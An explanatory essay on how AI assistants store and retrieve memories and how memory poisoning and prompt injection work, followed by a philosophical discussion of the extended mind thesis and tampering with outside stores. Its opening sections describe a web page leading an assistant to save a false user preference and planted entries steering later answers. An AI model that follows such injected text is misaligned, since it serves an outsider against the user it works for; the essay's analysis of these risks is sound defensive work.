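# Tampered memory in AI assistants and the users who trust it

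## How AI assistants store and retrieve memories

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so vendors have added persistent memory, where an assistant can store information about a user for later conversations. An assistant can also fetch documents, emails and web pages when it needs them to answer a question. People other than the user can get text into both the memory and the fetched material.

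Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant which accounting software to buy. The assistant recommends one product and adds that it fits her preference for the company that makes it, though she has never expressed such a preference. Some weeks earlier, she had asked the assistant to summarise a web page, and a marketer had placed text on that page that led the assistant to save a note saying she liked the company. The model read that note along with her question and used it as it would have used a genuine one.

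### Kinds of store

The simplest kind of memory is the memory entry, a single saved item that is often one sentence about the user. Examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include being an English teacher and not owning a car. Users can type an entry into a settings page or ask the assistant to save one during a chat, and several products also save entries without being asked.

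Past conversations form a larger and less structured store. Some assistants search old transcripts when a question seems to need them. Others condense the transcripts in advance into a summary of the user, which the software keeps revising. Answers based on a search are easier to trace, because a search result points back to a particular chat, while a sentence in a summary may draw on twenty.

Agents, which are AI assistants that can act through tools, for example by reading email, editing files or buying things, also keep memory files. These may include notes on how to do a job as well as facts about the person the agent works for. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that facts and skills can both be stored as text, although the software may have compiled a skill from records of several earlier tasks and will later load it as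 a procedure.

Finally, an assistant can fetch outside material for a single answer. Retrieval means fetching stored entries or outside documents and adding them to the model's input as it answers. Fetched web pages and shared documents stay on their website or drive, not in the assistant's memory, so whoever controls the website or drive can change their text.

By late 2026 the leading assistants combined several kinds of memory. ChatGPT can draw on saved entries, past chats, standing instructions from the user, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a new version of the system that revises memories as time passes. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that paying users in the US got it first and that free users would follow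 within weeks.

Claude's memory is on by default for free and paid personal accounts, but only paying users can search past chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude saves to this memory during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the memory as a list of short files that users can read, edit or delete. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, shares those files when it runs in the cloud, so information from a task can carry over into chat.

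The October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers saved instructions, chat summaries, "personalised insights" and information from connected apps. Adult subscribers in the US can connect Gmail, Drive, Photos, Search and YouTube history. In November, Google added a page called Memory summary, where users can see and correct what Gemini holds about them. The page is also officially limited to adult US subscribers, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports using it on a free account outside the US.

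Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, stores saved memories, custom instructions and details inferred from chat history. In a notice to administrators, the company scheduled the chat-history feature for general release between mid-September and late October 2026. The consumer version of Copilot also retains details from conversations, according to Microsoft.

### From writing to use

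Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at MemTensor, which makes memory software, divide the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, executing (using the memory), sharing and forgetting. The first four are enough to follow a memory from its origin to its effect.

A memory entry can come from the user's explicit request, the software's own summary of a conversation, something an agent observed while working, or another agent that shares its memory. In a typical design, the model triggers the save by producing a request to a memory tool along with its reply. The request contains the text of the new entry, and the surrounding program stores it. Formally, only the user's own assistant writes to the user's store, but anyone whose text the model reads can influence the model's save requests. Lin and colleagues see the central security question as whether the system authenticates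 and authorises an entry's source or lets outside content into memory as if the user had endorsed it.

Users may see little sign that an assistant has saved a memory. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows a subtle "Memory updated" signal. Claude saves information on sensitive topics such as health only for users who have opted in, and it displays a notice when it does. Anthropic mentions no equivalent notice for ordinary topics. In May 2026, when Copilot's memory was still in preview, Microsoft let employers' administrators switch it off but not restrict what kinds of information it stored.

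After saving an entry, the software indexes it, merges it with others, compresses it and sometimes drops it. These operations can change how an entry reads, as when a summariser turns a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and agents relied on the claim less when the researchers edited the notes. An entry that the software distils into a general lesson may also rank higher in later searches and look more authoritative. A rule that keeps recently or frequently used entries can preserve a planted entry while discarding a true one.

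Users of all four products can inspect and change at least some of their stored memories, though they may not do so. Other people may also have access. Microsoft keeps Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where an employer's administrators can search and delete them. Anthropic does not let the owners of a company account view or edit a member's individual memories, although the account's data exports include them. At Google, human reviewers read some of the data that Gemini collects.

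Finding out how an entry got there is harder. Microsoft's audit log does not record memory actions in Copilot, and Anthropic's log for business customers does not record members' edits. Gemini's Memory summary has a history of changes, and some ChatGPT plans offer a version history. Such a history can show when an entry appeared, but not necessarily whose text prompted it. That would require provenance, a record of where a memory entry came from and who or what wrote it.

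Information is hard to delete completely because it is often stored in several places. In ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, a saved entry can remain after the user deletes the chat that produced it. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini learned from a connected app to delete every chat containing it and disconnect the app, since Gemini can get the information again from either one.

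Retrieval comes next, and the program has to choose what to put before the model. A short summary can go in every time. Claude's older memory system, still in use at a small number of organisations, refreshes a summary every 24 hours and supplies it to each new conversation outside a project. Larger stores need a search. One common method converts the question and each stored text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares the question's list *q* with each text's list *e*, often by cosine similarity:

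$$\text{sim}(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

The similarity score approaches 1 as the two embeddings get closer to pointing in the same direction, and the program gives the model the highest-scoring texts. Some systems use keyword matching or a graph of linked facts, with or without embeddings. None of these methods alone measures whether a text is true or who wrote it, so a planted sentence will outrank a genuine one if it matches the question more closely.

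Users can at least partly see what an assistant retrieves. Claude shows its searches of past chats as a step in the conversation, with links to the chats it found. ChatGPT may list sources below an answer, although OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the response. Gemini has labelled answers that use saved information, but Google says the label sometimes appears by mistake.

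The assistant then places the selected texts alongside the user's question in the context window, the text that the model reads while composing an answer. There, an entry can affect the model's actions as well as its wording. ChatGPT may use remembered details to phrase a web search, so an entry can affect which pages the search returns and how the model interprets them. In an agent, an entry can affect which tools the model calls and how it uses them.

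None of this requires the user to be present. Since August 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. A stranger's email can therefore reach the model while the user is away, though actions that require approval wait for the user.

### Why models confuse information with instructions

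A language model receives the vendor's rules, the user's question, the memory entries and the fetched web page as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it computes each new token from everything before it. It has no separation between commands and data, which conventional software can keep apart. A database program, for example, can receive a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so it will not run anything the customer types in the name field.

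Vendors mark off the parts of the model's input and train models to give the user's words more authority than the text of a fetched page. This training helps, but it can fail on text unlike anything in the training data. The markers themselves do not stop a sentence in a web page from influencing the model as a sentence from the user would.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in the text it retrieves would not solve the problem either, because users often want it to follow some of them. For example, a user may ask an agent to install a program by following its manual. Instructions are even harder to separate from information in memory entries. A saved request for vegetarian recipes is both a fact about the user and an instruction for future conversations. The model has to infer from context whose wishes a piece of text expresses, and an outsider can write text that misleads it.

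Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting the model to treat text it reads as an instruction, even though the user never gave it. The text may be in a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the user's account, only a way to get the model to read the text.

### Memory poisoning and injected retrieval content

In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, explains that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends. Memory poisoning puts a false or manipulative entry into an assistant's persistent memory, and that entry can affect a conversation weeks later in which the attacker plays no part. Prompt injection is one way to do this. The entry does not have to contain an instruction; the shop owner's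 was just a false statement about what she liked.

The delay between storing a memory and retrieving it makes poisoning hard to catch. Lin and colleagues describe a kind of attack in which an agent reads a manipulated web page during routine browsing, summarises it into a memory entry, and retrieves that entry days or weeks later for a different task. A filter that examines one exchange at a time never examines the page and the later action together. Researchers have measured how often such attacks succeed in a range of settings, and the rate depends on the system.

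Injected retrieval content is outside text, such as a fabricated product review, that someone has planted so that an assistant will fetch it and rely on it in an answer. The text may carry a prompt injection, or it may simply be false. It can work without being saved to the assistant's memory of the user, and it lasts as long as the page stays up and the assistant's search keeps returning it.

A poisoned memory entry affects one user, or everyone who shares the store, whenever the program retrieves it, while a planted web page affects every user whose question brings it up, including people who have turned memory off. ChatGPT, for instance, offers a temporary chat that ignores existing memories. If the shop owner asked the question there, the false note would have no influence, but a web search could still return a planted review. A user who finds a bad entry can delete it, but has to rely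 on the site's owner or the search company to deal with a bad web page.

Assistants turn fetched material into memory, so the boundary between the two is not firm. An assistant can retrieve a stranger's email as long as the message is in the inbox and the app is connected. Once the assistant has discussed the email in a chat, the chat holds a copy of the information, and memory may draw on that chat later. OpenAI notes that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT does not delete past conversations that used its content. In the shop owner's case, the marketer could have taken the web page down the next day, and the note would still have been in memory when the owner asked about software.

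## When an outside store counts as part of someone's memory

The shop owner never read the note that the marketer planted in her assistant's memory, so it would be odd to say the note changed her mind. But people do read their own notes and calendars, and some rely on them as readily as on anything they remember. Some philosophers hold that records used this way can be part of a person's mind. If they are right, someone who alters the records may be altering what that person believes.

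The extended mind thesis holds that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind if they play the right role. Most of the debate goes back to *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. The paper begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds for a quarter turn, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant did the same rotation, it would seem to be part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull. Clark later called this test the parity principle, which says that if a process would count as cognitive in the head, it also counts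 as cognitive outside it.

### Otto and Inga

To extend their argument from rotating shapes to beliefs, Clark and Chalmers describe two imaginary New Yorkers. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. At any given moment, people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Philosophers call these dispositional beliefs.

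Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks up what he needs. When he hears about the same exhibition, he finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

The usual explanation of Inga's walk is that she wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say the same explanation fits Otto, except that his belief is stored in his notebook instead of his brain. The address is there when he needs it and guides what he does. In their view, playing that role makes stored information a belief.

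Clark says in *Memento's Revenge* (2010) that the most common objection is still what he calls the "Otto 2-step": Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark replies that Inga could equally be described as believing only that her memory holds the address. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without having beliefs about it, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he does the same. This reply works only for people who use their notebooks like that. Someone who opens a notebook hoping that he copied the address correctly does have a belief about the notebook, so the 2-step describes him well.

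Clark and Chalmers also consider smaller differences between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory. Otto cannot read his notebook in the dark, but Inga's memory is also unavailable to her while she is asleep. Otto has to look at a page, but the robot in *The Terminator* also sees recalled information displayed before its eyes, and they think this makes little difference to whether it has beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward and differs only in having mistakenly written in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that he believes the museum is there. On this account, two people with identical brains can have different beliefs because their notebooks contain different addresses.

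### The trust conditions

Few notebooks matter to their owners as much as Otto's does to him. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features that make his case a clear one, which are the trust conditions:

1. Constant use: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information would be relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: he accepts the information as soon as he retrieves it.
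4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook as a consequence.

The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly it involves a belief, and some cases may have no definite answer. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to lack several of them, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. They thought another person could also store someone's beliefs, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals, which they suggest might even be a case of extended desire. Of the examples in their paper, the waiter is the closest to an assistant that keeps a file on a user's preferences.

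Clark later used three conditions, which no longer included past endorsement. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, its information must be easy to access, and the person must accept that information more or less automatically, without the scrutiny people usually give to others' opinions. Otto's notebook meets all three conditions, as would a brain implant, but a book in Clark's home library does not.

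Phone access to Google also does not count as part of someone's memory, because it does not meet the trust condition. This depends on how people treat search results, so it could change without any change in the technology. Other uses of a phone can meet the conditions better. Record and Miller write in *Taking iPhone Seriously* (2018) that Chalmers considers his iPhone an example of the extended mind and that Clark agrees.

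### What Otto believes after a stranger alters the notebook

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe the new information if someone had tampered with his notebook. They say they won't give categorical answers to this and several other puzzle cases, but we can use their conditions to work through this one.

Suppose a stranger changes 53rd Street to 51st Street in Otto's notebook while he is asleep, in a good imitation of his handwriting. When Otto wakes up, he still uses the notebook constantly, has easy access to it and automatically endorses its contents. If those three conditions are enough to make the notebook part of his memory, he has lost his belief that the museum is on 53rd Street and now believes it is on 51st, even before he opens the notebook.

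If belief also requires past endorsement, he does not believe that the museum is on 51st Street, because he never accepted that address; the stranger put it in the notebook. He has also lost his old belief, assuming that his brain kept no trace of it, because the notebook no longer contains the old address. He then has no belief about where the museum is, but he will still set off confidently for 51st Street as soon as he wants to go.

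On both readings, he forms an ordinary conscious belief when he looks up the address. The readings differ on whether the stranger changed a belief the night before or set a trap that would later produce one.

Past endorsement becomes harder to apply once Otto has read the altered entry. He has now consciously accepted 51st Street, so half of the condition is met the next time he looks. The other half, that the entry is there because he endorsed it, seems not to be met, since the stranger wrote it. Someone could object that the entry remains in the notebook partly because Otto read it and left it alone. If that is enough, the condition excludes a forged entry only until Otto is first fooled by it, and after that the entry counts as his own belief.

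Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed something in the past to believe it now. They call this requirement "arguable", because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If a surgeon altered Inga's brain so that she recalled 51st Street as confidently as she recalls anything else, she would walk there and be surprised to find no museum. It would be natural to say that she had believed it was there, even though she never consciously accepted the address. If tampering can give Inga a belief, it seems that it could give Otto one too. Clark and Chalmers allow that a belief's history may matter, as long as present features matter most.

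Clark and Chalmers also attribute to Twin Otto the belief that the museum is on 51st Street, without saying how the wrong address got into his notebook. He may have misheard the address and written down what he accepted, or he may have accepted 53rd Street and written the wrong number by mistake. He meets the condition of past endorsement only in the first case.

There is still a reason to keep the past-endorsement condition. Critics of the thesis worry about "cognitive bloat", in which far too many things become part of the mind. Without the condition, someone who always consults a reference book and accepts whatever is in it might count as believing pages he has never read. The condition excludes those pages, and it excludes the stranger's entry for the same reason.

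The possibility of tampering is a separate matter from actual tampering. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Inga's memory is safer than Otto's notebook, which someone could take away. They reply that Otto can nearly always get at his notebook, and that Inga's memory could fail her too, for instance if she drank too much or a surgeon interfered with her brain. They argue that since these possibilities don't stop Inga from having beliefs, the possibility of losing the notebook shouldn't stop Otto from having them either.

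Clark and Chalmers concede that a notebook that was often missing when Otto needed it might not count as part of his memory, because its information could not guide his actions. This concession does not cover a notebook that people often alter, because false entries guide action just as well as true ones.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that outside stores are open to deception by other people. Clark replied that what matters is whether Otto notices. If someone began to interfere with the notebook and Otto became cautious about it, the notebook would stop being part of his mind at that point. Awkwardly, this means that a forgery can become one of Otto's beliefs if he never detects it. If he does detect it, the whole notebook may stop being part of his mind, including all the true entries. Unfounded suspicion would have the same effect.

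### Objections to the thesis

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that the ink in Otto's notebook has the wrong kind of meaning to count as part of his memory. The words "53rd Street" mean something only because people share conventions for using them. Adams and Aizawa call this derived content. They hold that thoughts have meaning without any convention, and that human cognition depends on states with this underived meaning, which seem to exist only in brains.

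Clark doubts that the distinction is clear, but grants it for the sake of argument. He points out that a person can solve a problem by picturing a Venn diagram. The overlap between the circles stands for shared members only by convention, but picturing them is still thinking. Adams and Aizawa could answer that the picture works only by triggering brain states with underived meaning. Clark replies that the same is true of Otto's notebook when Otto reads it.

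The remaining case is the notebook while it is closed. To address it, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words, which they call up and read when they need them. He is confident that everyone would count the stored images as part of the Martians' minds. He also quotes Adams and Aizawa's concession that it is unclear how far every state in a cognitive process must involve underived content. Clark thinks this concession settles the matter. It does weaken the objection, but a determined opponent could still say that the Martians have a library in their heads and remember only what they read from it.

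Adams and Aizawa also argue that no single science could cover both brains and notebooks. Human memory has regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, and they doubt that people's use of notepads, photo albums and tattoos has comparable ones. Clark replies that the thesis concerns how stored information guides thought and action, and that different mechanisms can fill the same role. He suspects that the mechanisms inside the brain differ from one another just as much.

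Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, applies the four trust conditions to the brain and concludes from psychological research that it meets only one, constant access. People store information they never accepted if it seems relevant enough. At any given time, they cannot reach much of what they have stored. They also do not automatically accept what they recall, but judge it by signs such as how detailed it is and how easily it came to mind.

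Michaelian thinks external memory is not a kind of memory. The main difference is that the brain rebuilds a memory each time, mixing in other information, and the stored traces themselves change, while people use notebooks to keep information exactly as it was. The brain may rebuild memories because the same system also imagines possible futures. Loosening the conditions so that a person need only trust some of what the store contains would still let Otto's notebook pass, but Michaelian thinks the new version would miss this difference too.

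Michaelian points out that this conclusion is less damaging to the thesis than it sounds. Storing information unchanged would count as cognitive if a part of the brain did it, so by the parity principle it also counts when a notebook does it. The practical advice is to study how notebooks make up for what brains do badly, instead of treating one as a replacement for the other. Clark accepts that notebook entries do not shift and merge as memories do, but says what matters is how they guide Otto once he retrieves them. The contrast between stored entries and memories is weaker for AI assistants, whose software may merge and rewrite what it stores.

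If people check their own recollections, as Michaelian's evidence suggests, then automatic endorsement seems to be a stricter standard than memory itself meets. This also matters for tampering, because someone who accepts every entry in an outside store without checking it would be trusting the store more than a healthy person trusts memory.

Aizawa later attacked the trust conditions with a story about two students, summarised in a review of the collection *Extended Epistemology* (*Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, NDPR 2018). Opie studies hard for an exam and scores 92. Otis skips class, copies the material onto cards, reads them secretly during the exam and also scores 92. When the professor questions him, Otis says that his cards meet the trust conditions. She fails him anyway, and Aizawa takes her side, arguing that the conditions imply that Otis has a cognitive ability he lacks.

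The reviewer suggests that exams may have special rules about what deserves credit, so the story may not show much about belief in general. Clark and Chalmers could also reply that Otis made his cards for a single exam, and they consider consulting a book as a one-off much weaker grounds for attributing a belief. This reply would fail if he had carried the cards for years and used them every day, but he would then resemble Otto much more closely.

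Record and Miller apply the conditions to a driver who navigates by phone. A responsible driver keeps checking the directions against the road, and so does not trust the phone automatically. According to NDPR, they conclude that philosophers should reject the trust condition and reconsider the thesis.

### Whether trust has to continue

An altered notebook can meet Clark's three conditions as well as an accurate one, and two proposals would add a condition that might distinguish them. J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup, also in *Extended Epistemology*, suggest that the person must have a reliable and non-circular way of confirming that the store is reliable. The NDPR reviewer explains that this creates a puzzle about Otto, because checking the notebook against itself would be circular and his own memory is too poor to check it against. The reviewer adds that most theories of knowledge have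 trouble with circularity, so the puzzle may not be a special problem for extended minds.

In *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, Oliveira (2025) proposes maintainability as a condition designed with AI in mind. A notebook stays as its owner left it unless someone interferes, but an AI system can change after a person starts to rely on it, and can also change the person's preferences. Maintainability requires the person to keep judging whether the tool is reliable, trustworthy and accessible for as long as they use it. If it fails on any of these, the person must stop using it, and the extended mind ends. Oliveira also wants AI systems to have an off switch before anyone relies on them in this way, and advises people not to form such close ties with AI until they understand it better.

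Oliveira grants that the condition is only partly new, since the original conditions make little sense unless they continue to hold. It is also in tension with automatic endorsement, because a person who is always evaluating a store is not simply accepting what it contains. Both can be met if Otto accepts entries as he uses them and reviews the notebook from time to time. But rereading the notebook would not expose a good forgery. He would need to compare it with a map, a friend's recollection or another source the stranger had not touched.

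### Tampering as a wrong to the person

Clark and Chalmers end by suggesting that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter morally in the same way as interfering with the person. Chalmers later applied the idea to phones, writing that, if the thesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft (quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*).

Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), turn this into an argument with two premises. The first is that intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for mental or other faculties is personal assault. Here they draw on a UK legal precedent that defines bodily injury to include injury to the parts of the body responsible for a person's "mental and other faculties". The second is that devices can be among those parts if they are integrated well enough with the person's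 thinking. This premise depends on the thesis, which they do not try to prove. They conclude that intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly an assault.

They compare two cases in which a hacker disables someone's laptop with malware. One laptop is brand new. The other's owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings around the way he works. If the argument is sound, only the second owner has suffered an assault.

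An opponent might say that the owner can buy another laptop and restore his files. Carter and Palermos answer that cutting off someone's arm would still be more than property damage even if bionic arms were just as good. They also point out that an attacker may target the online account or the backup itself. They conclude only that the idea of extended assault deserves serious consideration.

Carter and Palermos's argument may not cover Otto, because they do not use the trust conditions. They count a device as part of the mind only when person and device continuously affect each other, as when someone works out a long calculation on paper. Phone numbers stored on a SIM card and shopping lists fail this test because the influence runs in one direction. Otto's looking up a museum's address in his notebook seems to fail for the same reason. Altering the notebook could therefore count as interfering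 with his mind under Clark's conditions, but only as tampering with a useful object under theirs.

*New humans?* (Carter, Clark and Palermos, 2018) examines how extended knowledge would change people's obligations as well as their rights. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a smartphone. If the phone is part of its owner's mind, the law should protect it as more than property. But if the owner also counts as knowing whatever the phone can find, ignorance becomes a much weaker excuse.

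In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), Clowes, Smart and Heersmink discuss a version of the Otto case in which an intruder changes the address in his notebook to 43rd Street while he sleeps. They say that the intruder seems to have changed one of Otto's dispositional beliefs. They also borrow Carter's distinction between manipulation that gives a person a new belief and manipulation that removes an old one, and the intruder's change does both.

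Clowes and colleagues show that a rule against altering a person's extended mind without prior consent would forbid too much. Suppose someone relies on an app for basketball statistics, and its maker finds a bug that produces wrong figures. Fixing the bug changes what the user believes, but the user would want it fixed. To ask permission, the maker would need to know who the user is, which would reduce the user's privacy. The maker may also have to monitor how people use the app to know whether it is part of anyone's mind. The rule is even less reasonable when the store is another person, because that person would need permission to change their own mind.

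Some philosophers reject the thesis and hold that cognition is only embedded, meaning that outside tools affect thinking, sometimes profoundly, but are never part of the mind. If they are right, Carter and Palermos's second premise is false, and altering a notebook is not in itself an assault. Clowes and colleagues point out that many of the moral concerns remain. The law still protects people's property, and private records are still private. The stranger has still forged an entry to deceive Otto, which is wrong whether Otto's belief was in the notebook all along or forms when he reads it.

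Whether or not the store counts as part of someone's memory, the harm from tampering also depends on how much the person relies on it. Carter and Palermos mention people with dementia or brain damage who use phones in place of their memories. Corrupting those records would harm them more than it would harm most people.

The thesis does make a difference if Otto never looks up the museum again. If it is true, and past endorsement is not required, the stranger changed one of Otto's beliefs that night. If it is false, the stranger defaced a notebook and tried to deceive Otto, but did not change his mind.

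## What the trust conditions predict when others can write to the store

Other people can get at Otto's notebook far more easily than at his brain. Sterelny (2004), in *Externalism, Epistemic Artefacts and The Extended Mind*, based an objection to the extended mind thesis on this difference. People keep their diaries, address books and compasses in a space they share with others, some of whom stand to gain by deceiving them. They are therefore wary of what they find there, which makes consulting these tools not much like remembering.

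### Sterelny's objection and Clark's reply

The objection is based on evolution. The parts of one body survive or die together, so natural selection favours accurate signals between them, and the brain has little need to vet those signals. Signals from outside the body may come from a hiding predator or a bluffing rival. Clark gives the example of a cat that stops and looks hard before trusting an apparently safe path across a lawn.

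Life in groups makes deception harder to spot. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, retells one of Sterelny's examples. A young baboon sees an adolescent dig up a tuber and screams as if attacked. Its mother chases the adolescent away, and the young baboon gets the tuber. To see through this trick, the mother would have to work out what her own child wanted. Sterelny concludes that people need extra intelligence to use outside records safely, so the records do not reduce the brain's workload, and that a firm boundary separates the brain from the records.

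Clark accepts that outside information is open to sabotage but denies that people guard against all of it. He cites experiments on change blindness, in which viewers of a short film fail to notice large changes to the scene while attending to something else. Stage magicians rely on the same weakness. Clark argues that the brain uses the visible scene as a memory store it can consult at any time, and that it doesn't check for this sort of trickery because it is rare in daily life. Conversely, people who believe that aliens are inserting thoughts into their heads are suspicious of information that never left their brains. Clark therefore proposes to judge how closely a channel resembles memory partly by how little a person guards against being deceived through it.

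The film experiments show that people sometimes use their eyes in this unguarded way, but the finding may not extend to how people read their own notes, because a film viewer has no reason to expect sabotage and loses nothing by missing it.

Clark expects Sterelny to answer that the test is how easily others can deceive a person, whatever defences that person puts up. He thinks this would be unprincipled, because the right sort of trickster could corrupt any channel. An alien might interfere with the synapses directly, and psychologists already know how to create false memories. A notebook is safer than biological memory in one respect, since if Otto had written down the colour of a car in an accident, an experimenter could not distort the note as he might distort a recollection. For Clark, the standard is the vulnerability that is normal in a person's surroundings, and people's checking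 habits are a good guide to it. If Otto does not worry about forgers, he suggests, that may be because "the channel is as secure as it needs to be".

This last step is doubtful for a new technology. People's habits reflect a danger when they have lived with it long enough to learn from it. Assistants have had persistent memory for only a few years, and someone misled by a planted entry may never find out, so a user's lack of worry is weak evidence that the store is safe.

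Clark concedes at the end that information in a public space probably never works in quite the same way as information in the brain. But he thinks demanding an exact match would be too strict, since the details of how people use what they remember may differ from person to person and from hour to hour.

### Guards that take no attention

Parsell identifies a tension in Clark's position. A store that other people can write to stays reliable only if something guards it, but an owner who keeps checking it no longer accepts its contents automatically. Parsell answers that the store can be guarded without the owner's attention.

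The brain may check for deception without extra effort. In some models of the mind, knowledge is spread across a single network, and everything the network has learned affects every judgement. If people have learned to detect cheats, that learning would automatically affect how they deal with others. This argument depends on a disputed view of how brains work. Even if that view is right, it shows only that checking could be effortless, and such checking might still miss a good forgery.

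The owner can also rely on the environment to protect the store. Sterelny grants that Otto would recognise an insertion in someone else's handwriting. A private code makes entries hard to forge, a password keeps strangers out of a phone, and automatic backups protect against theft. With these protections, the owner can read entries without suspicion and still be fairly safe.

Handwriting and passwords don't help when the outside store is another person, so Parsell appeals to trust instead, and admits that this argument is more speculative. Checking up on a partner or a teacher can damage the relationship and so make the other person less dependable. Parsell thinks that in a good relationship, deception is less likely than a lapse of one's own memory.

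These guards work less well when software writes the entries. Handwriting can't expose a planted entry in an assistant's memory, because the entry is in the same typeface as the others and may be in the assistant's own phrasing. The closest equivalent would be a record of where each entry came from. A password keeps strangers out of the account, but the assistant will still read their web pages on the user's behalf and may save what it finds there. A backup preserves false entries along with true ones. Parsell's reason for not checking up on a partner doesn't apply either, since an assistant will not take offence when its user inspects its memory.

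### Why a trusted store is hard to examine

*What 'Extended Me' Knows* (Clark, 2015) describes a related problem about knowledge, starting from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's view that people know something only if they are right through their own ability. Pritchard imagines a man called Temp, who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match it. Temp's beliefs are always true, yet he does not know the temperature, because the helper deserves the credit.

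Pritchard thinks Otto does have knowledge, partly because he noticed his memory failing and deliberately took up the notebook to compensate. Clark answers that he and Chalmers left this detail out of the story on purpose, because people do not usually think of their memory as equipment whose reliability they should assess. So the better a store works as part of the mind, the harder it is for its owner to exercise care over it. If Otto examines the notebook's reliability, it looks like an external tool, but if he doesn't, then on Pritchard's view he seems not to know what he reads in it.

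Clark's solution is for the brain to take care unconsciously. He draws on a theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and weights each source by how reliable it has been in similar circumstances. He imagines a second thermometer reader, Temp2, whose helper takes every Wednesday off. Temp2's brain gradually associates Wednesdays with bad readings, and she stops attending to the thermometer on those days without noticing that she distrusts it. Otto's brain could assess his notebook in the same way.

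Temp2's brain can learn because the bad readings follow a pattern and because it gets some sign that they are bad. A careful forger leaves no such pattern. Otto will still find out that a museum address is wrong when he gets there, but the shop owner could use slightly inferior accounting software for years without learning that a marketer had chosen it for her. Unconscious checking should therefore work much better against false addresses than against false preferences.

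Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with little checking if their surroundings are friendly. His example is Jenny, who arrives in an unfamiliar town and gets directions from a passer-by. She now knows the way if the passer-by is reliable, the town is not full of dishonest informants, and she would have rejected an obviously false answer. Much of what people know depends on friendly surroundings.

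### Why someone is likely to tamper

In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett argues that outside stores often sit in hostile surroundings. Supporters of the extended mind like to cite the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued that a spider's web is as much a product of the spider's genes as its legs are. Spurrett points out that Dawkins wrote far more about parasites, such as cuckoo chicks that induce reed warblers to feed them. Dawkins considered two ways a parasite can control its victim, through the victim's senses or from inside its body. If thinking extends into the world, a parasite can also interfere with the part outside the body.

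Suppose a reed warbler put a marker in its nest after each feeding trip and stopped for the day when it counted three. A cuckoo chick could get extra meals by pushing out a marker. The bird's eyes and brain would work perfectly, but the count would be wrong. In Spurrett's human version, a community that lives by plundering shipwrecks supplies ships with charts that are accurate everywhere except near its own rocks. Each safe voyage would give the captain another reason to trust the chart.

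Spurrett predicts that if a method of manipulation brings its user a net benefit, and someone or something can discover it, it will probably occur. Companies are especially well placed to discover such methods because they can test variations on their own customers. The prediction is hard to refute, since a method that never appears may have offered no net benefit or been too hard to find. Still, it gives a reason to look for tampering wherever tampering is easy and profitable.

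Spurrett reports that Sterelny sees less danger of tampering with public resources. Someone might alter Otto's notebook in a high-stakes dispute, but is unlikely to alter the maps in a subway station, because so many people use different copies at unpredictable times. Replacing enough of them to misdirect one passenger would cost too much. Spurrett replies that a ship may have only one chart, and that whoever controls an app can shape what its users see as thoroughly as a casino owner does.

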